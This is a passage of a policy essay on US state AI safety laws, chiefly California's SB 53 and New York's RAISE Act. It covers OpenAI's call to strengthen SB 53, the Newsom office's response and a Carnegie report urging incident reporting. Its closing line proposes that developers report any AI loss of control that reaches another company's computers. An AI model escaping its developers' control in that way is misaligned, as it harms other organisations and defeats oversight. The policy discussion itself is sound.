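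The most useful finding may be that people who want less once they have a weak policy want more again when they learn how little it does. If that is right, the Hugging Face attack should have revived demand for a stronger law, and something like that happened. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). But it also warned against the outside evaluations that Massachusetts was considering.

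Governor Newsom's office gave a more worrying answer when Mission Local asked about the attack and the veto of SB 1047. A spokesperson replied that the question ignored SB 53, which "was designed to be updated". Politicians can deflect criticism by pointing to an existing law, even after it has failed to cover the event in question. But Americans for Responsible Innovation recalled that Newsom himself said in 2025 that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

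In New York, two bills to strengthen the frontier rules failed in the session after the RAISE Act became law. That could mean legislators thought they had done enough. But most bills fail, and the act had not yet taken effect, so opponents could reasonably ask to see how it worked first.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the Carnegie report that Ball advised on, treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. It calls the law a "critical first step" that should not be the last. It says California should build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that does AI research without human help. The report's contributors know the subject well, but several have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, so not all of them are detached from it.

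California legislators will have a chance to make such changes every year, because SB 53 directs a state agency to recommend annual updates to the law's key definitions. The definition of a critical safety incident is an obvious place to start. A small amendment could require developers to report any loss of control that reaches another company's computers, even if no one is hurt.
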